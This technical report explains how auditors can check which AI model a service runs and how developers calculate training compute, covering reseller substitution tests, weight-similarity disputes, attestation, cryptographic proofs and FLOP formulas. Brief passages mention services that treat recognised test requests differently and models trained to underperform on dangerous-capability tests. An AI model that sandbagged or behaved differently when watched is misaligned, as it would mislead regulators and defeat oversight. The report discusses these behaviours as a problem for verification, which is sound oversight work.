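| Two-sample | Answers from a trusted copy | About 250 answers from each side | Median of 77% for rounded or watermarked models | 5% by design, but 29 of 30 trials with changed settings |
| Rank-based | The weights | 100 answers from the service, 10,000 from a local copy | Often catches 4-bit versions; no better than guessing on two 8-bit ones | 5% by design |
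| Knowledge-boundary | A trusted service | 105 to 681 questions, depending on the model | 155 of 155 full substitutions | 0 of 44 honest trials |
| Single-token | A trusted service | 240 one-word answers | About 90% | About 10% |
| Likelihood tails | The weights | 200 answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with one answer in ten replaced | At most 6.9% at 26 honest services |

### Resellers

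The strongest evidence of substitution on the open market concerns resellers, which sell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries that the developer doesn't serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services through the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a service crafted questions and compares its answers with a database of known models.

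Eleven of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model from the one they advertised, and three more matched the right model unusually poorly. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. The tool raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions when Zhang and colleagues tried it on services they had set up themselves. But it flagged honest services 19 times out of 30 in Fang and colleagues' trials with changed prompts and settings, so some of the eleven may have been running the right model in an unusual configuration.

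Ordinary test scores don't settle whether a model is the declared one. "Gemini-2.5-flash" got 84% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% at all three resellers, yet LLMmap matched it to Gemini-2.5-flash each time. At another point of comparison, Qwen2.5-7B seemed to be standing in for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, but it scored 43% on a set of hard science questions, against 45% for the real model, so an auditor using only those questions would not have noticed the difference.

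Fang and colleagues tested 28 services on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. On one platform, the answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the stored answers on 48% of the questions, while the real model's own answers differ from each other on about 4%. They also tested seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, and flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one. Accidental differences in settings are unlikely to follow price so closely, though the test can't show what the cheaper versions were.

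Resellers matter to a regulator mainly because research and safety tests may depend on them. If a laboratory tested "GPT-5" through a reseller, its findings might describe GLM-4-9B instead. The laboratory should state in its report which service it used, and preferably access the model directly from the developer.

### Closed models

Checking a reseller is comparatively easy because the developer's own service can act as the reference. A regulator checking the developer of a closed model has no independent reference, since the developer is the only official source of answers. If Heron-2's developer moved every customer to a cheaper model, the reference answers would also come from that model, and the two samples would match.

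The best solution is for the auditor to obtain the weights, check that their hash matches the declared one, and run the model on a machine the developer doesn't control. The auditor can then use any of the five tests, with the same system prompt and settings as the service.

If the developer won't release the weights, the laboratory that tests Heron-2 in March can record a fingerprint while it has access. A regulator could put the same 300 questions to the public service in September. A mismatch would show that something had changed since March, and the developer would have to explain what. The method can't show that the March model was the declared one.

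A cooperative developer can also let the auditor mark the model in advance. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains a small add-on for each declared model that makes the model slightly favour a secret set of words when it summarises its reasoning. Anyone with the secret list can later count those words in a summary. A high count shows that the declared model probably wrote the summary, but a provider could still have another model write the answer. To connect a particular answer to particular weights, an auditor needs secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

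A service may also treat requests that it recognises as tests differently from ordinary ones.

### Comparing weights to check claims of independent training

A developer may also declare that it trained a model from scratch. Public money can depend on this claim, and weights inherited from another model may affect the compute total. A model's answers offer only hints about its origins. Bruckner found that answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. The similarity calls for an explanation from Writer but doesn't establish what happened. Later training can also hide a model's origins. An NVIDIA model known to be built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

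If both sets of weights are available, an auditor can compare them directly. Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, but most of its weights stay close to the original's. The auditor also needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be, which is hard to establish.

Cosine similarity, a common measure, treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The lists 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises and the other falls, because all the numbers are positive and close to 1. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it compares only how the numbers vary around their averages. For these two lists it is −1, the lowest possible value.

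### Upstage and GLM

This distinction decided a public dispute in South Korea. The government was running a contest to choose national AI models and required the five teams to train their own. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

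Ko's evidence came from comparing the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko pointed to 96.8% similarity in some parts of the models. Ko called it regrettable that a company had submitted a suspected copy to a taxpayer-funded project.

Upstage denied the claim and held a public verification session in Seoul the next day, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented the company's case. Solar's published code contained parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face. According to Digital Today, Upstage said it had used them to make the model easier to run, as the licence allows, and corrected the licence notice. Reusing such code doesn't show that a company copied the weights.

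The best evidence for Upstage eventually came from Sionic AI, the company that had accused it. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and added two controls: INTELLECT-3, which its developers openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
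|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM (disputed) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (derived) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM (unrelated) | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine similarity, Solar was less like GLM than Phi was. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case someone had shifted the order, and found no match. The company withdrew its technical conclusion but noted that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model with 100 billion weights, so comparing them alone can't show whether a model was copied. The analysis removed the evidence for copying but did not prove that Upstage had trained every part of Solar from scratch.

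The dispute ended within days with a public apology and technical verification, as Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*. Upstage stayed in the contest and advanced to the third round in August, along with SK Telecom and LG AI Research, according to Money Today (2026).

### Naver and Qwen

Naver Cloud's entry in the same contest failed even though the facts were barely disputed. Its model used a vision encoder, a network that turns images into numbers a language model can process. Critics pointed out that the encoder resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver acknowledged using Qwen's. The Investor identifies the source as Qwen 2.5-VL 32B.

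The dispute was over what Naver's declaration of independent development covered. The ministry's rule let teams use open-source designs but required them to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data. Naver had used the encoder's weights unchanged. According to Asia Business Daily, Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own. The newsletter SemiAnalysis defends Naver, arguing that the encoders are separate neural networks.

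On 15 January, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and another team, NC AI (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Based on scores alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated. The ministry then reopened a place, but Naver decided not to bid for it.

Naver's defence is reasonable if "model" means the part that produces language, but fails if it means everything the team submitted. An auditor should ask for separate statements of origin for the language model, the encoders, the tokenizer and any filter models. Comparing weights can then show whether a statement is false, but the authority has to decide beforehand which components must be original.

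### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that similarly accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group calculated how widely the attention weights (the ones that relate words to each other) were spread in each layer, then compared the layer-by-layer pattern in the two models. The correlation was 0.927.

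This measure subtracts the averages, so it avoids the error in the first Solar analysis. But it reduces the millions of attention weights in each layer to a few summary numbers, and two teams that used similar designs and training recipes might get similar profiles without sharing any weights. The 0.927 is therefore weak evidence of shared weights without the same figure for many unrelated models of similar design.

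Reuters reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. The lab said that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, that the architecture contained important innovations, and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. Reuters could not establish who was behind HonestAGI.

The dispute appears to have ended without an independent examination that both sides accepted. Huawei's denial was itself a declaration that outsiders could not check from the finished weights alone. Dated checkpoints from the first days of training would have been better evidence, because a model built on Qwen would resemble Qwen most closely at the beginning, while a model trained from scratch would start from random weights.

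## Using secure hardware and cryptographic proofs to show which model ran

Statistical tests can suggest which model a service runs, but they can't tie a particular answer to a particular set of weights. A developer can provide stronger evidence by running Heron-2 on hardware that signs a record of what it loaded, supplying a mathematical proof with an answer, or saving the model's answers so that a trusted party can recalculate some of them. All three methods need the developer's cooperation and a declared hash to compare against.

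### How remote attestation works

Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program runs and the rest of the computer can't read or change its memory. The protection also applies to the server's operating system and the staff who administer it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside. For Heron-2, it could work like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor the source code of the program that runs the model. The auditor reads it, builds it and calculates its hash.
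2. The server loads the program into the protected area, and the processor hashes it.
3. The program loads Heron-2's weights and hashes them.
4. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number chosen for this one request.
5. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, the weights' hash and the nonce, using a key that is meant never to leave the hardware.
6. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the program's hash with the expected one and the weights' hash with the declared one.

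Without the nonce, the developer could reuse a genuine attestation from last month. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic signed statement as

*σ* = Sign(Hash(*code*), *nonce*),

which doesn't mention the weights. Their hash is in the statement only if the program puts it there. A dishonest program could copy the declared hash from a text file without ever opening the weights, and the processor would still produce a valid signature. The auditor therefore has to read the program or rely on someone who has.

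Large models mostly run on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines processor and GPU attestation in a system that uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The processor and the GPU set up an encrypted channel, and the final statement includes evidence from both.

| Signed statement | What it covers | Whom the auditor has to trust |
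|---|---|---|
| Processor's attestation | The program loaded at the start, the nonce, and any hashes the program adds, such as those of weights, questions and answers | The processor's maker and whoever checked the program |
| GPU's attestation | The GPU's firmware, driver and security settings | The GPU's maker |
| Developer's manifest | The hashes declared for Heron-2 | The developer |

### Attested audits

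An auditor can use the same method to tie a test result to the weights that produced it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the protected area can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring program. The protected area runs the test and publishes the score, with an attestation that contains the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore can't train the model on them.

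Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B. They rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. They put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without the protection. Their price for the protected version is $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

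The 4-bit model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, partly because it had less room for text. The protocol can attest that a particular 4-bit file came from particular full-size weights, so the auditor doesn't have to rebuild the file. But a regulator shouldn't treat the two versions as interchangeable when their scores differ by 7.5 points.

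Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested evaluations, single answers and whole chat sessions on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Running the general-knowledge test on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 when the questions were in protected memory. When the questions were on disk, it took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8, because the program had to hash each one as it read it in case someone had changed the file.

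Attesting a single answer took 43 seconds, compared with 15 seconds without attestation. Hashing the inputs and outputs, mostly the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, took 27 of those 43 seconds. Over a session of 50 prompts, attestation raised the total only from 227 seconds to 256. At the same speed, hashing Heron-2's 140 gigabytes would take about four minutes, so the developer would want to do it once at start-up and keep the weights in protected memory.

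These comparisons leave out the slowdown from the protection, because the baseline runs also used it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured that slowdown by running the same models with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured services lost about 1–3% of their speed, and a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips. Standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured neither start-up and attestation time nor whether the protection resists attack. Still, one obstacle to auditing large models has largely gone since 2025, when Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not yet work together.

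Developers have been slow to offer attestation to their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI offered attested answers through its programming interface. Ansari blames product decisions, since the technology exists, and expects that developers could comply with a legal requirement in two to three years. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports, however, that Microsoft, which Ansari did not include, runs a language model in a protected virtual machine on its Azure cloud and publishes which versions of the model, serving software and system prompt it has approved.

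Some ordinary services sign part of their output. Anthropic, for example, signs Claude's reasoning so that its own service can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. An auditor can't use that signature to find out which weights produced the text.

### What an attested audit proves about the tested and served models

Suppose a laboratory tests Heron-2 in this way and finds no dangerous capabilities. If the attestation is valid, the regulator can conclude that the weights with the declared hash, run by the program the auditor checked, got the reported score on the test questions. This would expose the earlier mix-up between the checkpoints of 3 March and 24 March.

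The attestation doesn't show whether the test questions were any good. A developer could also have trained Heron-2 to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and an honestly run test would then give a misleadingly low score. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a very difficult open problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In principle, secure hardware could verify that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard to do without revealing the developer's secrets.

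An attested test also does not show which model the developer serves afterwards, so Schnabl and colleagues have the serving machine attest as well. The program in its protected area checks the weights against the hash from the audit and stops if they do not match. If they match, it returns an attestation with every answer, containing the answer, the audit result, and hashes of the model and the prompt.

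Someone who checks this attestation knows that the audited weights produced the answer. They can also tell if the developer changed the prompt on its way to the model, because the hash would no longer match the prompt they sent. A developer who wants to add a system prompt should do so inside the protected area, where the program can hash it separately.

The evidence covers only the answers that come with an attestation. If 70% of Heron-2's traffic runs on attested machines, the regulator learns nothing about the other 30%, which might include all the free accounts. The regulator should ask how much of the traffic is attested and which customers it comes from. It should also have ordinary users save their attestations, because a developer that recognised the regulator's requests could send only those to attested machines.

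### When the developer owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the guarantees of secure hardware already in commercial use. Intel and AMD have replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks, though vendors have fixed some weaknesses with updates. Chantasantitam and colleagues likewise do not intend their system to withstand physical attacks.

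This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents a server, since the cloud company has little reason to attack its own customer. It is much less reasonable for a regulator checking a developer that owns its data centre, because the person making the declaration may also have physical access to the chips. If that person obtained a chip's signing key, they could produce a genuine-looking signed statement that Heron-2 was running on a machine that had never loaded it.

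The simplest precaution is to run attested tests in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. The auditor should also reject attestations from chips whose firmware has known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that a regulator can choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the weights or the test questions.

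Third-party data centres are less practical for the service itself, which may run on thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should require hardware that shows signs of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof hardware is an unrealistic standard. Inspectors would then have to visit and look for those signs. Petrie and colleagues want to go further by enclosing each AI chip in a case that erases its secret keys when someone tries to open it. No such product exists yet, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers as an open research problem.

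### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to Heron-2's weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. When the model answers a prompt, the developer sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor can check it without learning anything else about the weights.

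Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a server reports that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks a random list of numbers *r*, say (1, 2), and compares two results:

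- *B* times *r* is (17, 23), and *A* times that is (63, 143).
- *C* times *r* is also (63, 143).

If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, the second result would have been (63, 145). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes over a thousand times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product. A server that can't predict *r* has little chance of getting a wrong product past the check. Proof systems for language models apply related random checks to every step of the calculation and use commitments so that the auditor doesn't need to hold the matrices.

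*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) produces a separate proof for each of a language model's layers, the repeated blocks of calculation that make up the model. Each proof shows that the layer used the committed weights, and hashes link the layer's output to the next layer's input. The developer could not replace a layer or insert another model's results without breaking this chain.

Proofs used to be feasible only for small models or single tokens, but the latest systems are much faster. The figures for zkLLM come from *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's answers despite small numerical differences. The figures for the two newest systems come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

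| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 minutes (projected) | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds for one pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for the commitment | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches | Yes |

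Solberg built Sable, and Anthropic built FlashProve. Both run on a single GPU, though FlashProve also needs about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The two models differ less than their parameter counts suggest, because Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

Cryptographic proofs now seem more practical for audits than Ansari judged in September 2026. Ansari thought that they cost too much to use on the leading models and needed years of further research. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as calculating the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. An auditor could therefore have 1,000 answers proved for about $64, though proving every answer would still be far too expensive for a busy service.

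Sable checks every token of an answer, as well as the random choices and the point at which the answer stops. By default, FlashProve checks one token per proof, and it doesn't check random choices. An answer that the provider had cut short would still pass FlashProve's check. However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely, so Sable in its current form is meant for open models.

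Sable and FlashProve also require a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Language models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can vary slightly between machines, but a proof requires a calculation with exactly one correct result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

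If Heron-2's developer proves answers from the whole-number version but serves the ordinary one, the proofs don't cover the answers users receive. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version, and the laboratory would have to test that version. Someone with access to the weights also has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model with the declared hash. Anyone who holds Sable's original weights can do this by repeating the conversion and recalculating the commitment. For a closed model, the auditor could do this once on the developer's premises.

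The auditor still has to trust the software that checks the proofs. Solberg reports that Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

Developers can reduce the computation a proof requires by proving only part of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of a model's layers, and includes a single run on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. If a developer changed one of that model's 80 layers, a check of eight random layers would find the change only 10% of the time. If the developer used a completely different model, any of the eight would expose it, provided the developer had to commit to the whole calculation before learning which layers the auditor would check.

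*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) samples even less, revealing only individual values along a path through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama-2-7B. But the proof contains some of the model's weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to disclose.

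### Recalculating a sample of answers

A trusted auditor that holds a copy of Heron-2 can run the model again. The developer saves each request and answer with the settings used, and the auditor picks some of the requests at random and recalculates the answers. The copy's hash has to match the declared one.

A service that runs the model it declares may still not reproduce its own answers exactly, because computers round as they add, and so the order of addition affects the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can depend on the software and on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word may then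 change too.

The auditor can avoid this chain reaction by checking the saved answer word by word instead of generating a new one. For each word, the trusted copy takes the original request and the saved answer up to that point, then calculates a score for each possible next word. If the copy's two best candidates score 7.31 and 7.30, rounding could easily explain why the service chose the second, but it almost certainly can't if the scores are 7.3 and 4.1. The auditor can run the declared model on several types of hardware beforehand to learn how many small mismatches an honest service produces.

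Services also choose words partly at random, so the developer has to save the seed, the number that determines those choices. Otherwise, the developer could attribute many mismatches to chance. The auditor should help choose the seed, because a developer who chose it alone could try many seeds until one made the declared model reproduce a cheaper model's answer.

Solberg describes another method from 2025, TOPLOC, in which the service returns a compact record of the model's internal values with its answer. The verifier recalculates these values and accepts the record if the two sets are close enough. Methods of this kind, including *DiFR*, tolerate numerical differences, whereas Sable removes them. A trusted party that held Sable's whole-number version could rerun an answer and expect an exact match, using a small fraction of the computation a proof requires.

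Re-computation needs no special chips, and recalculating one answer in 1,000 adds about 0.1% to the computing bill. The auditor can calculate how many answers to check in the same way as for random server inspections, but would still have to tell when an answer came from another model. That could be hard if the other model was Heron-2 with slightly rounded weights.

The developer also controls the saved records. It could omit some answers, or replace them with new ones from the declared model before the auditor arrived. A daily hash of the records, stored outside the company, would reveal later changes, and users' own copies of their conversations could reveal omissions. The records may contain private messages, so the auditor might have to recalculate the answers on the developer's premises, preferably on a machine the auditor brings.

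### Choosing between the approaches

For Heron-2, the best combination available now is probably to run an attested test in an independent data centre and then recompute a random sample of the saved answers. A developer that defeated the hardware's protection would still have to explain any answers that did not match. Proofs would be most useful where the regulator trusts neither the chip makers nor anyone who could hold a copy of the weights, as might happen between rival states. None of these methods can confirm the training compute figure in the filing.

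| Approach | Trust needed | Cost | Maturity in December 2026 | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Chip makers, whoever checked the program, and anyone with physical access to the server | About 1–3% of speed if well configured, plus time for hashing | Chips and cloud servers on sale; few attested model services | What unattested machines run; that nobody tampered with the hardware |
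| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, the checking software, and whoever matched the commitment to the declared hash | For Sable, 41 to 50 times the original calculation | Research systems, demonstrated on models with up to 400 billion parameters | What the service runs if it doesn't use the whole-number version; answers without a proof |
| Re-computation | Whoever holds the trusted copy, and whoever keeps the records | About one extra run for each sampled answer | Research methods that work on ordinary hardware | Changes small enough to pass for rounding; answers missing from the records |

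## Calculating a training compute figure

A developer can't determine a model's training compute from its finished weights, so it has to calculate the figure from other information. The European Commission describes two methods in an annex to its guidelines. One uses the model's size and training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. Developers may choose either, or another method that is accurate enough. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

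### From the model's size and training data

In training, a language model predicts the next token of a text (the forward pass) and then works out how to change its weights to reduce the error (the backward pass). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many. The total is about six operations per weight and token, so

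*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. A token counts again each time the model reads it. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that read 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion in total.

Heron-2 has 70 billion parameters. If it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure in its filing.

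The guidelines offer this formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. For these models, Erben and colleagues recommend that *P* include only the active parameters, those used for a given token.

The formula also leaves out part of the computation for attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

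### From the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is the utilisation, the average share of that speed that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

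Suppose Heron-2's developer used 4,096 NVIDIA H100 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so together they could have performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They performed 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if utilisation was 40%.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to establish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, which would put Heron-2 between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission assumed 50% in two examples for which it had only the chip-hours. The same assumption would put Heron-2 at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold, so a developer in this position should measure utilisation instead of assuming it. It also shouldn't use the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays, because that is usually the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100%.

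Engineers often measure utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the chips process per second by 6*P* and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer averages this over the whole run and puts the result into the hardware formula, the chips and the time cancel out, leaving 6*PD*. The two methods then agree whatever the values of *P* and *D*, so their agreement is no evidence that those values are right.

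### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published enough numbers for anyone to try both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first method gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and well above the EU threshold.

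For the second method, DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two results agree if utilisation was about 33%, which is well within the usual range.

The two calculations match less closely than they appear to, because the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, while the hours also include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Counting only the 2.664 million pre-training hours gives an implied utilisation of 35%.

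*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a more detailed count of about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula (6 × 37 billion). That raises the pre-training total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also reports two utilisation figures, 38.9% and 43.7%, for the same chips running at the same speed. The lower figure counts only comparisons between a token and earlier ones, while the higher also includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need. Engineers use both conventions, and the higher figure gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training.

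An outside calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gave a lower result, 2.9 × 10²⁴, by applying the paper's own general formulas for language models to DeepSeek-V3.

| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Outside scaling formulas | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 250 billion operations per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-training hours at 43.7% utilisation | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
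| All hours at an assumed 50% utilisation | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens (wrong for this model) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

All but the last are well below 10²⁵, so the choice between them did not affect DeepSeek-V3's position under the AI Act, but it would matter for a model trained with three times as much compute.

### The number format

The peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second applies to 16-bit calculations. The same chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the matrix multiplications, though it kept attention and some other parts at higher precision. At the 8-bit peak, the chips could have performed about 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which lowers the implied utilisation from 33% to 17%.

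The training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in both cases, because the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of its precision. Combining the 8-bit peak with the 33% utilisation would double the figure to 6.6 × 10²⁴, and combining the 16-bit peak with the 17% utilisation would halve it. A developer should therefore state which format its peak speed and utilisation refer to. If different formats share a chip and the developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total.

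### Repeated operations

Chips often perform more operations than training the model requires. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass uses. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so engineers delete some and have the chips recalculate them during the backward pass.

If the chips repeat the whole forward pass once, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 1.33 times as many. A ratio of 1.5 would mean nine operations, which could happen if memory was so limited that the chips had to recalculate some results twice.

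Developers can repeat much less of the calculation. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that repeats only part of the attention calculation, and gives the ratio as roughly 1 + *s*/(6*h*), where *s* is the length of the text in tokens and *h* is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). With *s* = 4,096 and *h* = 8,192, the chips do about 8% more work. DeepSeek also repeated only some steps that take little computation.

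The Commission lets developers leave these repetitions out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which counts each operation once, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes the repetitions. To leave them out, a developer using the hardware method needs model utilisation. If Heron-2's chips had a model utilisation of 40% and repeated work at a ratio of 1.5, their hardware utilisation would be 60%. The training compute figure would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using model utilisation and 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP using hardware utilisation. The Commission's formula refers only to "GPU utilisation", so a developer could easily use hardware utilisation and notify the Commission about a model that it could have treated as below the threshold.

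### What the developer has to count

The guidelines define "training compute" differently for each threshold. The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP counts the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. The systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP counts cumulative compute, which also includes compute used for other work meant to improve the model before release. A model can therefore have two correct figures under the same law, so a declaration should state which one it gives.

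Synthetic data can account for much of the difference. If the data is private, the developer has to count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. Generating a token takes about 2*P* operations. If the developer keeps ten of every 100 samples, as in the Commission's example, it generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, which takes 20*P* operations if the generating model is the same size as the one being trained. Training on the kept token takes only 6*P*.

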